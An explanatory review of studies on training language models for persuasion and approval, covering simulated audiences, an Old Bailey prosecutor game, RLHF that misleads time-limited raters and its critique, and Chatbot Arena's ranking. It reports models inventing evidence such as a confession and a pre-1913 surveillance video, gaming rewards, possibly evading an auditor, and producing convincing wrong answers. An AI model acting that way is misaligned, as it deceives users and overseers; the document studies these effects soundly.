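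The audience was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, playing 20 characters. Some came from films, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. For each source, the model being trained wrote two messages. Each character read both, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. The characters never saw the source, so they could judge a claim only by how plausible it sounded.

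El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they kept the message that most characters preferred, discarded the other, and trained the model to produce the winner. This is one round of the selection arithmetic, followed by training on the winners. Text feedback goes further and also trains the model to predict what each character wrote about the two messages. It reduces this loss:

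−log P(*winning message*) − Σ log P(*comment by character i*)

Here P is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text, and the sum covers all 20 characters. Rejection fine-tuning uses only the part before the sum. A vote shows which pitch won, while a comment might also show that a customer liked the mention of long battery life. Neither loss depends on whether the message is true.

Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task. The gains were modest. An even contest would give 50%, and the trained models won between 50.1% (Qwen in sales, after rejection fine-tuning) and 57.5% (Qwen on social media, after text feedback). GPT-4o checked the messages for problems:

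| Problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
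| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Both methods made the problem more common in every row except one. On social media, Llama won more likes while inventing less.

The results look neater in the paper's abstract because it combines figures from different models and methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase came from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. For elections, the abstract takes the gain in votes from Llama and the increases in disinformation and populism from Qwen. The social media figures, however, all come from Qwen after text feedback.

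A large relative increase can also be a small change in absolute numbers. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 23 pitches to 27 out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's increase on social media, from about 17 posts to 49, is much harder to dismiss as chance. The paper's error margins come from running GPT-4o's check three times, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new batch of messages.

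In these results, GPT-4o flagged a message as "disinformation" only if it contained a number or quantity that was missing from the source. For example, one article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote 80 in its post. The check would miss a false claim about which group carried out the attack, and would flag a correct figure that the model remembered from elsewhere. The sales check was broader and covered claims such as "silicone" in a pitch for a watch case whose description didn't mention that material.

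El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language increased again, but election disinformation did not change on average. On social media, text feedback raised Qwen's disinformation from 2.70% to 4.79%, while rejection fine-tuning lowered it slightly. Llama's starting rate differed between the two experiments (7.78% in one and 5.86% in the other) even though the untrained models never saw a description of the audience, so its apparent improvement in the main experiment may be partly noise.

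### How much of the gain came from false claims

The invented numbers can explain only a small part of Qwen's success on social media. Training added about 3.1 false posts per 100. If each of these won every vote instead of half, the win rate would rise by about 1.6 points, but it rose by 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, and many of the invented numbers look like a by-product of those changes.

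Selection alone may not explain the rise in false posts either. When a model picks the better of two posts and errors are rare, a false post nearly always competes with a true one. Even if the false post always won, the share of false posts would at most double, from 1.66% to about 3.3%, but with text feedback it rose to 4.79%. Perhaps Qwen learned a more specific style from the winning posts and then made up details to fit that style, but El and Zou did not test this. The starting rate is also too uncertain to rule out selection alone.

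El and Zou tested whether people shared the simulated audience's taste. Thirty-eight people compared pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair from the untrained Llama and the other from the version trained with text feedback. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost exactly the same rate as the simulated customers (55.9%). The significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although many concern the same pitch or come from the same person, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies.

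This check supports the gain in sales but provides little evidence about dishonesty. At a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have contained a misrepresentation, so people must have preferred these pitches mainly for other reasons. El and Zou did not run a similar check for the speeches or the social media posts.

### Prosecutors at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues chose a setting where made-up claims are easier to count. They used a collection of trials that Cheng, Shen and colleagues built from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913 (*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, 2026). Each trial comes with a numbered list of evidence, such as what a constable found under a bed. One model plays the prosecutor and sees the whole list. Another plays the juror and sees only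 the charge and the prosecutor's argument.

The main prosecutors were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the juror was the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The prosecutor argued in three rounds, and after each one the juror reported a probability that the defendant was guilty. A neutral juror started at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. After each game, the prosecutor received this reward:

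*R* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*F*

where μ₀ is the juror's starting probability, μ₃ is the probability after the third round, and *F* is a score for writing in the required format. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 0.10 to 0.82 earns 0.72 plus the format points. The prompt asked the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward was the same whether or not the evidence existed.

In these trials, any specific fact that appears in neither the list nor the charge is a fabrication, whereas a fact-checker in an ordinary debate has to search for outside support and may not find it. An AI auditor counted each new person, object, document, date or number that the prosecutor added. It did not count inferences, such as the argument that an innocent man would not have fled, and it counted distortions of real evidence separately.

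Against the stubborn juror, 100 steps of training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, out of a possible 0.90. This juror had instructions to discount weak evidence, and the trained prosecutors responded by inventing strong evidence. Fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. Nearly all of the smaller model's games against the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication, compared with 73% when it trained against the neutral juror.

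One case concerned two men accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The real evidence was fairly good. A constable had found the missing clothes under a bed in a room that one of the men unlocked, after both had denied seeing the bag. When this left the juror at 0.45, the trained prosecutor invented a confession in the defendant's handwriting and a surveillance video from a public house, although the trial took place no later than 1913, before surveillance video existed.

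A human juror might have asked about the video. The simulated juror was told that the prosecutor might withhold evidence but that whatever the prosecutor revealed "is always true", and there was no defence lawyer to object. The experiment therefore shows what training does when an audience trusts every factual claim, and it probably overstates how well the same invented claims would work on people who can check them.

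Wei and colleagues also tested the models on tasks outside the training, having them play a seller persuading a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient on how to have more energy. Both models fabricated substantially more in these roles after their courtroom training, and the larger one's fabrications more than doubled.

### Honest arguments also worked

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games for 42 tactics to find out which ones persuaded the juror. They classed 11 as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts, and the other seven put improper pressure on the juror, for example by dictating what probability to report.

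Strong cases are easy to win with any tactic, and some prompts produce better arguments than others. The researchers therefore subtracted the average effect of each trial, and of each combination of model and prompt, from both the final belief and the use of each tactic, then correlated what remained. Misrepresenting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly correlated with success. But logical argument and anchoring (presenting a first piece of information as the reference point for what follows) were also correlated with larger shifts in belief.

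A model could therefore have earned more reward by reasoning better. Training on belief shift alone doesn't favour honest tactics over dishonest ones, so a model may settle on whichever are easiest to discover. Inventing a confession is probably easier for a small model than building a careful argument from seven awkward facts. The correlations do not prove that any tactic caused a shift. The label "aligned" is also generous, since it covers time pressure and appeals to what the listener already believes.

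### Deception or hallucination

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a prosecutor invents a letter and recognises that it isn't in the evidence, and hallucination when the prosecutor mistakes the letter for real evidence. To tell the two apart, they collected fabrications from before, midway through and after training, and asked the models whether each claim was a true fact about the case. One prompt gave the model only the case and the evidence list. The other replayed the trial until just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt with the question.

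The fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, which fits the confession and the pub video. Yet the trained models were worse than the untrained ones at recognising the same fabrications. All the models made more mistakes when they answered in the role of prosecutor. So the models could identify some fabrications as unsupported but accepted others as real. The test can't give an exact split between the two, because asking a model about a claim separately doesn't establish what it was representing when it wrote the claim.

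The researchers added a lesson in recognising fabrications to the models' training, using real evidence, paraphrases of it, copies with one detail changed, and the models' own inventions. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned tactics as before, which suggests that hallucination was not the main cause of those tactics. Training still rewarded the models for making false claims that they could identify when asked.

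### Guidance, clean examples and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried three other remedies. The simplest was guidance, a prompt that defined all 42 tactics and forbade the misaligned ones. Before any reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of different misaligned tactics per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. The researchers then had GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable OpenAI model, argue 200 of the cases, and trained the small models on 614 of its games that contained no misaligned tactics. Together, the two remedies reduced the number by 45.1% and 16.4%, respectively.

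Most of this benefit disappeared once the models were trained only to shift beliefs. In one game, a model given the full guidance listed the tactics it would avoid, including false claims. It then presented an invented letter, with a date and a statement that someone had checked it against estate records.

The third remedy changed the reward itself:

*R* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*F* − 0.3 × (number of different misaligned tactics used)

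Suppose an honest argument would raise the stubborn juror's probability from 0.10 to 0.60, while an invented confession would raise it to 0.95. Leaving out the format points, the original reward is 0.50 for honesty and 0.85 for invention. The penalty reduces the reward for invention to 0.55, so one invention still scores slightly higher than honesty. Adding a different misaligned tactic would subtract another 0.3 and could add at most 0.05, because the probability can't rise above 1.

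After 200 steps with penalties, the results were:

| Remedies used | Model | Change in misaligned tactics | Change in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and penalties | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Guidance, clean examples and penalties | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Combining all three worked best for both models and gave a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Clean examples the small models wrote themselves added little once the penalties were in place. The stronger model's examples probably helped because they showed honest ways of winning that the small models would not have found.

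The penalties still made the models less persuasive. Without them, the belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one. The penalties also reduced pressure on the juror more than they reduced distortion. This may be partly because the penalty counts each type of tactic only once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one document can invent five more without further penalty. Penalizing each fabrication would fix this, though Wei and colleagues did not test it.

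The same Qwen model played the juror, applied the penalties and counted the misaligned tactics afterwards, so the prosecutors may partly have learned to evade that particular auditor. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, some of them from penalised models, but they saw those verdicts before giving their own. The trends were similar with a DeepSeek model as the juror.

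In the case of the sailor's clothes, a prosecutor trained with all three remedies raised the juror's belief to 0.82 in two rounds, with no confession and no video. But it never mentioned that one defendant's wife had testified to carrying the bag into the front room herself. Leaving out inconvenient evidence isn't one of the misaligned tactics, so a model penalised for those tactics can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention, much as GPT-4o did when it argued for conspiracy theories using mostly accurate claims.

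### Do simulated audiences react like people?

Both experiments rely on AI listeners, but in a direct test, AI models matched human reactions only slightly better than chance. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/changemyview. In each pair, one reply had won a delta from the original poster and the other had not. Eight AI models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-4o-mini, the model that played El and Zou's audience, scored lowest.

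Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since a poster may reward one of two equally good replies. But the models also differed from people in consistent ways. Emotional appeals worked better on people than on the models, while appeals to credibility worked better on the models. Confident wording swayed people but not the models. Replies that went beyond the original post did better with people, while replies that stayed close to it did better with the models.

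The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the posters, so a second AI audience, like El and Zou's demographic one or the DeepSeek juror, is weaker support than a second group of people would be. The close match in the sales check is also inconclusive, because simulated and real customers can both prefer the trained model's pitches 56% of the time while disagreeing about which ones.

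AI models are also wrong about what makes writing popular. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 1.17 million answers from Reddit, Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu, each against other answers to the same question. It then had four models write answers aimed at different levels of engagement. The answers aimed at higher engagement contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Among real answers, explicit reasoning was weakly associated with lower engagement, while emotion and memorable expression were more strongly associated with higher engagement.

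To test the mismatch, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple predictor on the AI-written answers. Its rankings correlated at 0.947 with the engagement other AI answers were meant to get, but at −0.073 with the engagement human answers actually got. AI judges given four real answers identified the most popular one in 8% to 16% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing.

A model trained to please such an audience would probably learn to make more claims, and might invent some of them. Training on real likes might produce fewer invented statistics and more emotional manipulation. The mismatch matters less for persuasion, because the number of claims also predicted how much real participants changed their minds about politics. The mismatch also depends on how people give their verdict. When Zhang and colleagues showed people an AI answer beside a real one, they preferred the AI answer in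 60.4% of 134 comparisons, although they nearly always thought the real one looked more human.

False content does not always win more engagement from real audiences, either. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, trained a small Llama model on real comments and had it write new ones that accepted or denied climate change. They estimated each new comment's popularity from the likes on the most similar real comment:

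| Type of comment | Predicted likes |
|---|---|
| Accepts climate change | 3.23 |
| Denies it | 1.91 |
| Denies it in extreme terms | 2.37 |

Denial was about 0.6 times as popular as acceptance, so training a model to get likes in this setting would somewhat favor comments that agree with the science. But ordinary denial had the highest predicted number of replies, at 0.56 compared with 0.47 for acceptance, when the researchers averaged over the five most similar comments instead of one. Nobody posted any of these comments, so both figures are predictions.

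Better simulations may narrow the gap. Cheng, Shen and colleagues trained persuaders against jurors that weighed evidence in different ways, such as clinging to their first opinion. This produced 2.5% to 12% more belief change than training against ideally rational jurors alone. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) gives its simulated listeners different reasons to resist, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being told what to do, and rewards the persuader after every turn for changing the listener's belief. More realistic listeners would make these experiments more informative, but they would also make the trained models more persuasive without adding any check on whether the models' claims are true.

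El and Zou point out that some future audiences will be AI models, such as shopping assistants that read product descriptions for their owners, and in those cases a simulated customer is close to the real one. How well such assistants would resist false claims depends partly on what they already know. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o answered 55.85% of questions on a difficult knowledge test correctly, and three rounds of misleading arguments cut this to 27.32%. The misleading arguments overturned 51% of its correct answers, while arguments for the truth corrected 85% of its wrong ones, so the truth had an advantage (an *r* of about 0.6). A shopping assistant that reads an invented claim about a watch case has no such knowledge unless it can look up the product elsewhere.

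## Ratings by people who do not check the answer

The simulated juror in the courtroom experiments had no way to check what the prosecutor claimed. Human raters often can check an answer, but someone with a long document and three minutes may have to judge by how convincing the answer sounds. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that imitate such ratings. They reported that the models became better at convincing people but hardly any better at the tasks. Three other researchers have since found problems in the study's training code that may explain much of the result.

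### Correctness, human ratings and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards that an answer can earn. Correctness is what developers actually want. The human rating is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that verdict. They used two tasks for which they could measure all three:

| Reward | Reading task | Programming task |
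|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Matches the answer that 3 to 5 people chose without a time limit | Passes every test for the problem, 34 on average |
| Human rating | One person's verdict within 3 minutes | One person's verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training reward | Score from a reward model | Passes the two simplest tests |

In the reading task, the model received a passage, a question and two possible answers, and had to argue for the answer it chose. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Wen and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on this task twice, using a different reward model each time. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on the comparison site Arena, then called Chatbot Arena.

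For programming, the researchers first watched how people check code. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward required a program to pass two. The reward's correlation with human verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between different people's verdicts (0.63).

If the reward model and the human raters both give higher scores to answers containing, for example, anything that looks like a statistic, RLHF can raise both sets of scores while correctness stays the same.

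### More approval for wrong answers

Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, evaluated the reading answers. Ten students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The readers had the passage in front of them, and the programmers could run the code. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

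| Set-up | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model from judged arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated it only for questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In the second reading set-up, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

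An evaluator can err by accepting a wrong output or rejecting a right one, so we can use the changes in approval and errors to work out which outputs gained approval. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4. If correctness didn't change, practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. By the same calculation, about 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points in the first reading set-up went to wrong answers. In the second, evaluators accepted more wrong answers (up 10.8 points) and fewer right ones (down 4.8 points). The numerator of *r* for approval is the false positive rate, which rose by about 60% in programming. Acceptance of right programs stayed level, so *r* also rose by roughly 60%.

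The models earned this approval partly because RLHF removed signs that their answers were wrong. For a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported its choice with invented figures on the economic benefits for Britain and Australia, and an evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other.

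After training, wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on running tests instead of reading the code. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but every test its evaluator wrote. Before training, the model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

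Laziness doesn't explain the results. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

### Problems in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the code from this work, intending to build on it. They reproduced the original pattern on the reading task, in which the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Even the published model from before RLHF answered B to 88.5% of the questions.

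They traced this to missing text. During training, the code gave the model only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but far less than this. When Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it rated between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories as not containing enough information to settle the question. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it couldn't check whether the model being trained had found the right answer.

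The code for the programming experiment had a milder version of this problem. It truncated about 35% of the prompts, which contained the task and its tests, and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit favors dense code, which is also harder for people to read. However, Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

They then fixed and reran one experiment, the reading task with the reward model trained on human votes from Arena. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before choosing an answer. They told the reward model to distrust quotations that didn't match the story. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

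To find out which change mattered, they cut the stories again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the full text. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the new model or the new prompts must have been enough to remove it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was already close to guessing between two answers and its accuracy could not fall much further. It could still have learned to argue more persuasively for its guesses, and only human evaluators could show whether it had.

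Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading set-up or the programming training. Each run needed eight high-end chips for about three days, and they had an academic budget. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has already happened in products trained on their users' reactions. But they doubt whether this experiment shows how strong the incentive is when developers pay annotators to rate answers, a situation they consider importantly different from training on users' reactions.

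### The reply, and what remains of the result

Wen and colleagues replied in the version of the critique that appeared online in December 2025. They said the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, meant to simulate flawed supervision, and that they had never prompted or rewarded deception. They argued that a reward model without the article imitates real raters, who can't check a long article in a few minutes. They added that popular training software often cuts off long inputs. The leading laboratories may have the computing power to avoid this, but many smaller companies may not.

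Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentioned none of these choices and described the set-up as standard practice. In the earlier research Wen and colleagues cited as a model, the judges also lacked the full story but had other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were real.

The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the model being trained. A developer might well have raters who skip the document, but has nothing to gain from an advisor that hasn't seen it. The human results still count, because the evaluators had the whole passage and accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the untrained ones. It remains uncertain whether well-run RLHF would produce models like these.

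The dispute also suggests that the danger is greatest when a model lacks the information to be right. A model can raise its reward by being right more often or by sounding right more often, and without that information it can only do the second. Chandna and colleagues think this is why the original model guessed and then invented support for its guesses. Their experiments don't isolate that cause, because the original pattern did not return even when they cut the stories again. But another result fits the general idea that models mislead less when they are rewarded for being correct. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness, accuracy improved and the wrong answers fooled people far less often.

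Users often leave out information an advisor needs. Suppose a tenant asks an advisor whether a lease allows subletting but uploads only 2 of its 12 pages. The honest reply is to ask for the rest. A rater who hasn't read the lease may prefer a confident answer that cites a clause, and training on many such ratings would teach the advisor to invent clauses.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

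The Arena votes used to train one of these reward models also produce a public ranking, which companies use to evaluate and advertise their models. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. The site doesn't require voters to know the right answer or look it up, though some might.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a strength β and assumes that

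P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the same function as in the reward model's loss. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site then reports them on a scale like the one for chess players, on which a lead of *d* points means winning 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another has a lead of about 70 points. It gets the same 70 points whether people preferred its answers because they were correct or because they were longer.

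LMSYS, the research group that started the site, measured the second possibility in *Does style matter?* (2024). The group expanded the formula to include how much the two answers differed in length and in their numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists.

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers' values for a feature, divided by the sum of those values and then rescaled so that the four features are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 before rescaling, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each γ measures how much a feature helps to win votes, and each β now estimates a model's strength when both answers have the same style.

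Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit of *z* is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that much longer than the other wins about 56% of votes when the two models are equally strong. When LMSYS adjusted for style, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

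This adjustment can take away credit a model has earned, because a longer answer may deserve to win for setting out its reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and called the analysis observational. The adjustment does not correct for other sources of appeal, including a confident tone and agreement with the user, which Arena's voters favoured when people asked about morals or relationships. It also does not check whether answers are true, so it treats a false answer and a true one the same if they have the same length and format.

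### The experimental Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. It wrote long, chatty replies with plenty of emojis. Chatbot Arena's operators, then called LMArena, said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and tightened their rules. When they tested the downloadable version, it ranked about 32nd.

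The sample ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a public release of the ranking code, still include the experimental version. It scores 1067, about 12 points behind OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The scale works like chess ratings, so this gap means voters would have preferred it to o3 about 48% of the time.

The episode shows how far a company can raise a score by tuning a model for the voters. It doesn't show that the experimental version made more mistakes, because votes don't record whether an answer was right. For the same reason, the problem came to light through a mismatch between two versions of the model, not through the votes. If Meta had released the chatty version, its score would have been legitimate under the site's rules.

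### Arena in late 2026

The site, now called Arena, still ranks text models by anonymous votes and publishes results with and without style control. The leading models' scores are so close that their order means little. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points in the week to 6 September 2026 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505, a gap within the margin of error. All of the top ten had more than 1492 points, so voters would have preferred the first model to the tenth only about 52% of the time. IT之家 reminds readers that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

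Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), addresses the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Every model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the ranking.

Developers may still test several unreleased versions in private and choose which to launch, so part of the winner's lead will be luck. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 11 points. If a developer tested ten equally good versions, the best would on average score about 17 points too high, which is more than the gap between first and tenth place in September. Arena therefore marks the score as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. The new votes remove the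 luck but not any real advantage from tuning a model to what voters like. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the developers, which helps them improve their models and could help them learn the voters' tastes.

Arena's business has grown quickly. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that paid evaluations were bringing in $100 million a year by June. Arena therefore sells services to companies it ranks. It has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check its calculations, but not whether the voters were right.

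Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of ordinary chats on its site into contests between two models. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two more biases, found in the votes from these contests. People favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena corrected for both as it had for style, by adding terms to the formula.

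In June Arena also launched a ranking for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. The ranking uses votes and users' behaviour, such as whether they download a file or ask for another attempt. Counting behaviour can reward mistakes too. One score originally measured whether a model fixed an error right after the user pointed it out, so a model could earn credit only after making an error, and making more errors gave it more chances. In September Arena changed the score to count every turn it can judge.

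In October it added an Alignment Index, which checks agents' work for specific failures, including unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion". This is closer to checking an answer than to asking whether somebody liked it. But the index covers agents, and the main ranking of text answers still depends on votes.

### Why raters accept errors

Several features of an answer, such as an assertive tone, can make its errors harder to notice or easier to forgive. In 2023 Tom Hosking and colleagues found that people perceived fewer factual errors in answers written more assertively. Wen and colleagues cite this result as one reason raters approve flawed answers.

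In a 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, summarised in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people trusted an AI system's answers significantly more when they included phrases such as "I am sure". People also trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. Training on votes can teach a model to exploit this effect of length. Wen and colleagues describe an earlier model that produced longer answers of lower quality after training with a reward model based on votes from the question site Stack Exchange.

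Judging an answer by its length and confidence is often reasonable when a person wrote it, because people who know a subject well can usually say more about it and say it with more confidence. Length and confidence are much poorer clues about an AI model, which can write 1,500 fluent words on a subject it has wrong as easily as on one it has right. Training that rewards length and confidence makes them even less reliable.

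Oliveira and colleagues examined how raters combine such clues. In December 2025 they reported three rounds in which three people judged answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat. The first round had 10 questions about real events, the second had 7 about everyday problems, and the third had 6 designed to mislead, for example by asking about things that did not exist.

In the first two rounds, the evaluators scored many separate qualities from 1 to 5, but they mixed them up. For instance, some judged correctness by how deep an answer went, or relevance by whether they agreed with it. One complained that an answer was too brief to be fully justified, although it was clear and complete. Evaluators often took many references as a sign of credibility without checking whether the references were relevant or even existed.

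One question was a request for help catching a train to a meeting. DeepSeek's answer allowed extra time at the departure station but none before the meeting, and cited nothing to support its choice of bus. It still received mostly positive scores, which Oliveira and colleagues attribute to its length and apparent effort. The evaluators also disagreed about the relevance of an answer to this question, with one giving it the lowest score, one a middling score and one the highest.

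The evidence is limited because the study had only three evaluators, all members of the research team, and doesn't count how often they accepted a wrong answer. They also marked down some answers that were correct and well sourced. On the other hand, they were academics who knew the purpose of the study, so they might be expected to check more carefully than an ordinary user.

For the third round, the researchers replaced the scores with a simple form for reporting errors. One question asked about changes in a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education", which does not exist. Gemini's answer included this correction but then listed changes taken from other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem.

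## Research ideas rated for novelty, then carried out

The evaluators in the programming experiment could run the code, but a reviewer reading a research proposal can only score how new and promising the idea looks, because nobody has done the experiment yet. A proposal isn't true or false in the way an answer is, but it rests on a prediction that a method will work, and other people can test that prediction by carrying the idea out. A team at Stanford University did this with ideas from an AI system and from human researchers. Reviewers scored the AI ideas higher as proposals, but the AI ideas lost that lead once people had carried out both sets.

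### What the experts preferred on paper

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) to each write a proposal for a new way of prompting AI models, on one of seven topics such as factual accuracy or bias. For each human proposal, an AI system wrote one on the same topic. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style, and 79 experts reviewed them without knowing which ones the AI system had written.

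On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. A second set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers picked by hand from the system's output, averaged 5.81. The first set of AI ideas scored 0.27 points lower than the human ideas on feasibility, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI system was built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. It looked up related papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct. It expanded these into full proposals, which Claude then compared in pairs over five rounds to find the best. Claude was right 71.4% of the time in a test where it had to pick which of two real papers a conference had accepted.

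The reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) and excitement (0.85) but barely with feasibility (0.10). A funder who picked the proposals with the best overall scores would therefore have been choosing mostly by how new and exciting they seemed.

The reviewers also disagreed a lot. The researchers had half of the reviewers pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The equivalent figure for reviews of finished papers at one large conference was 71.9%.

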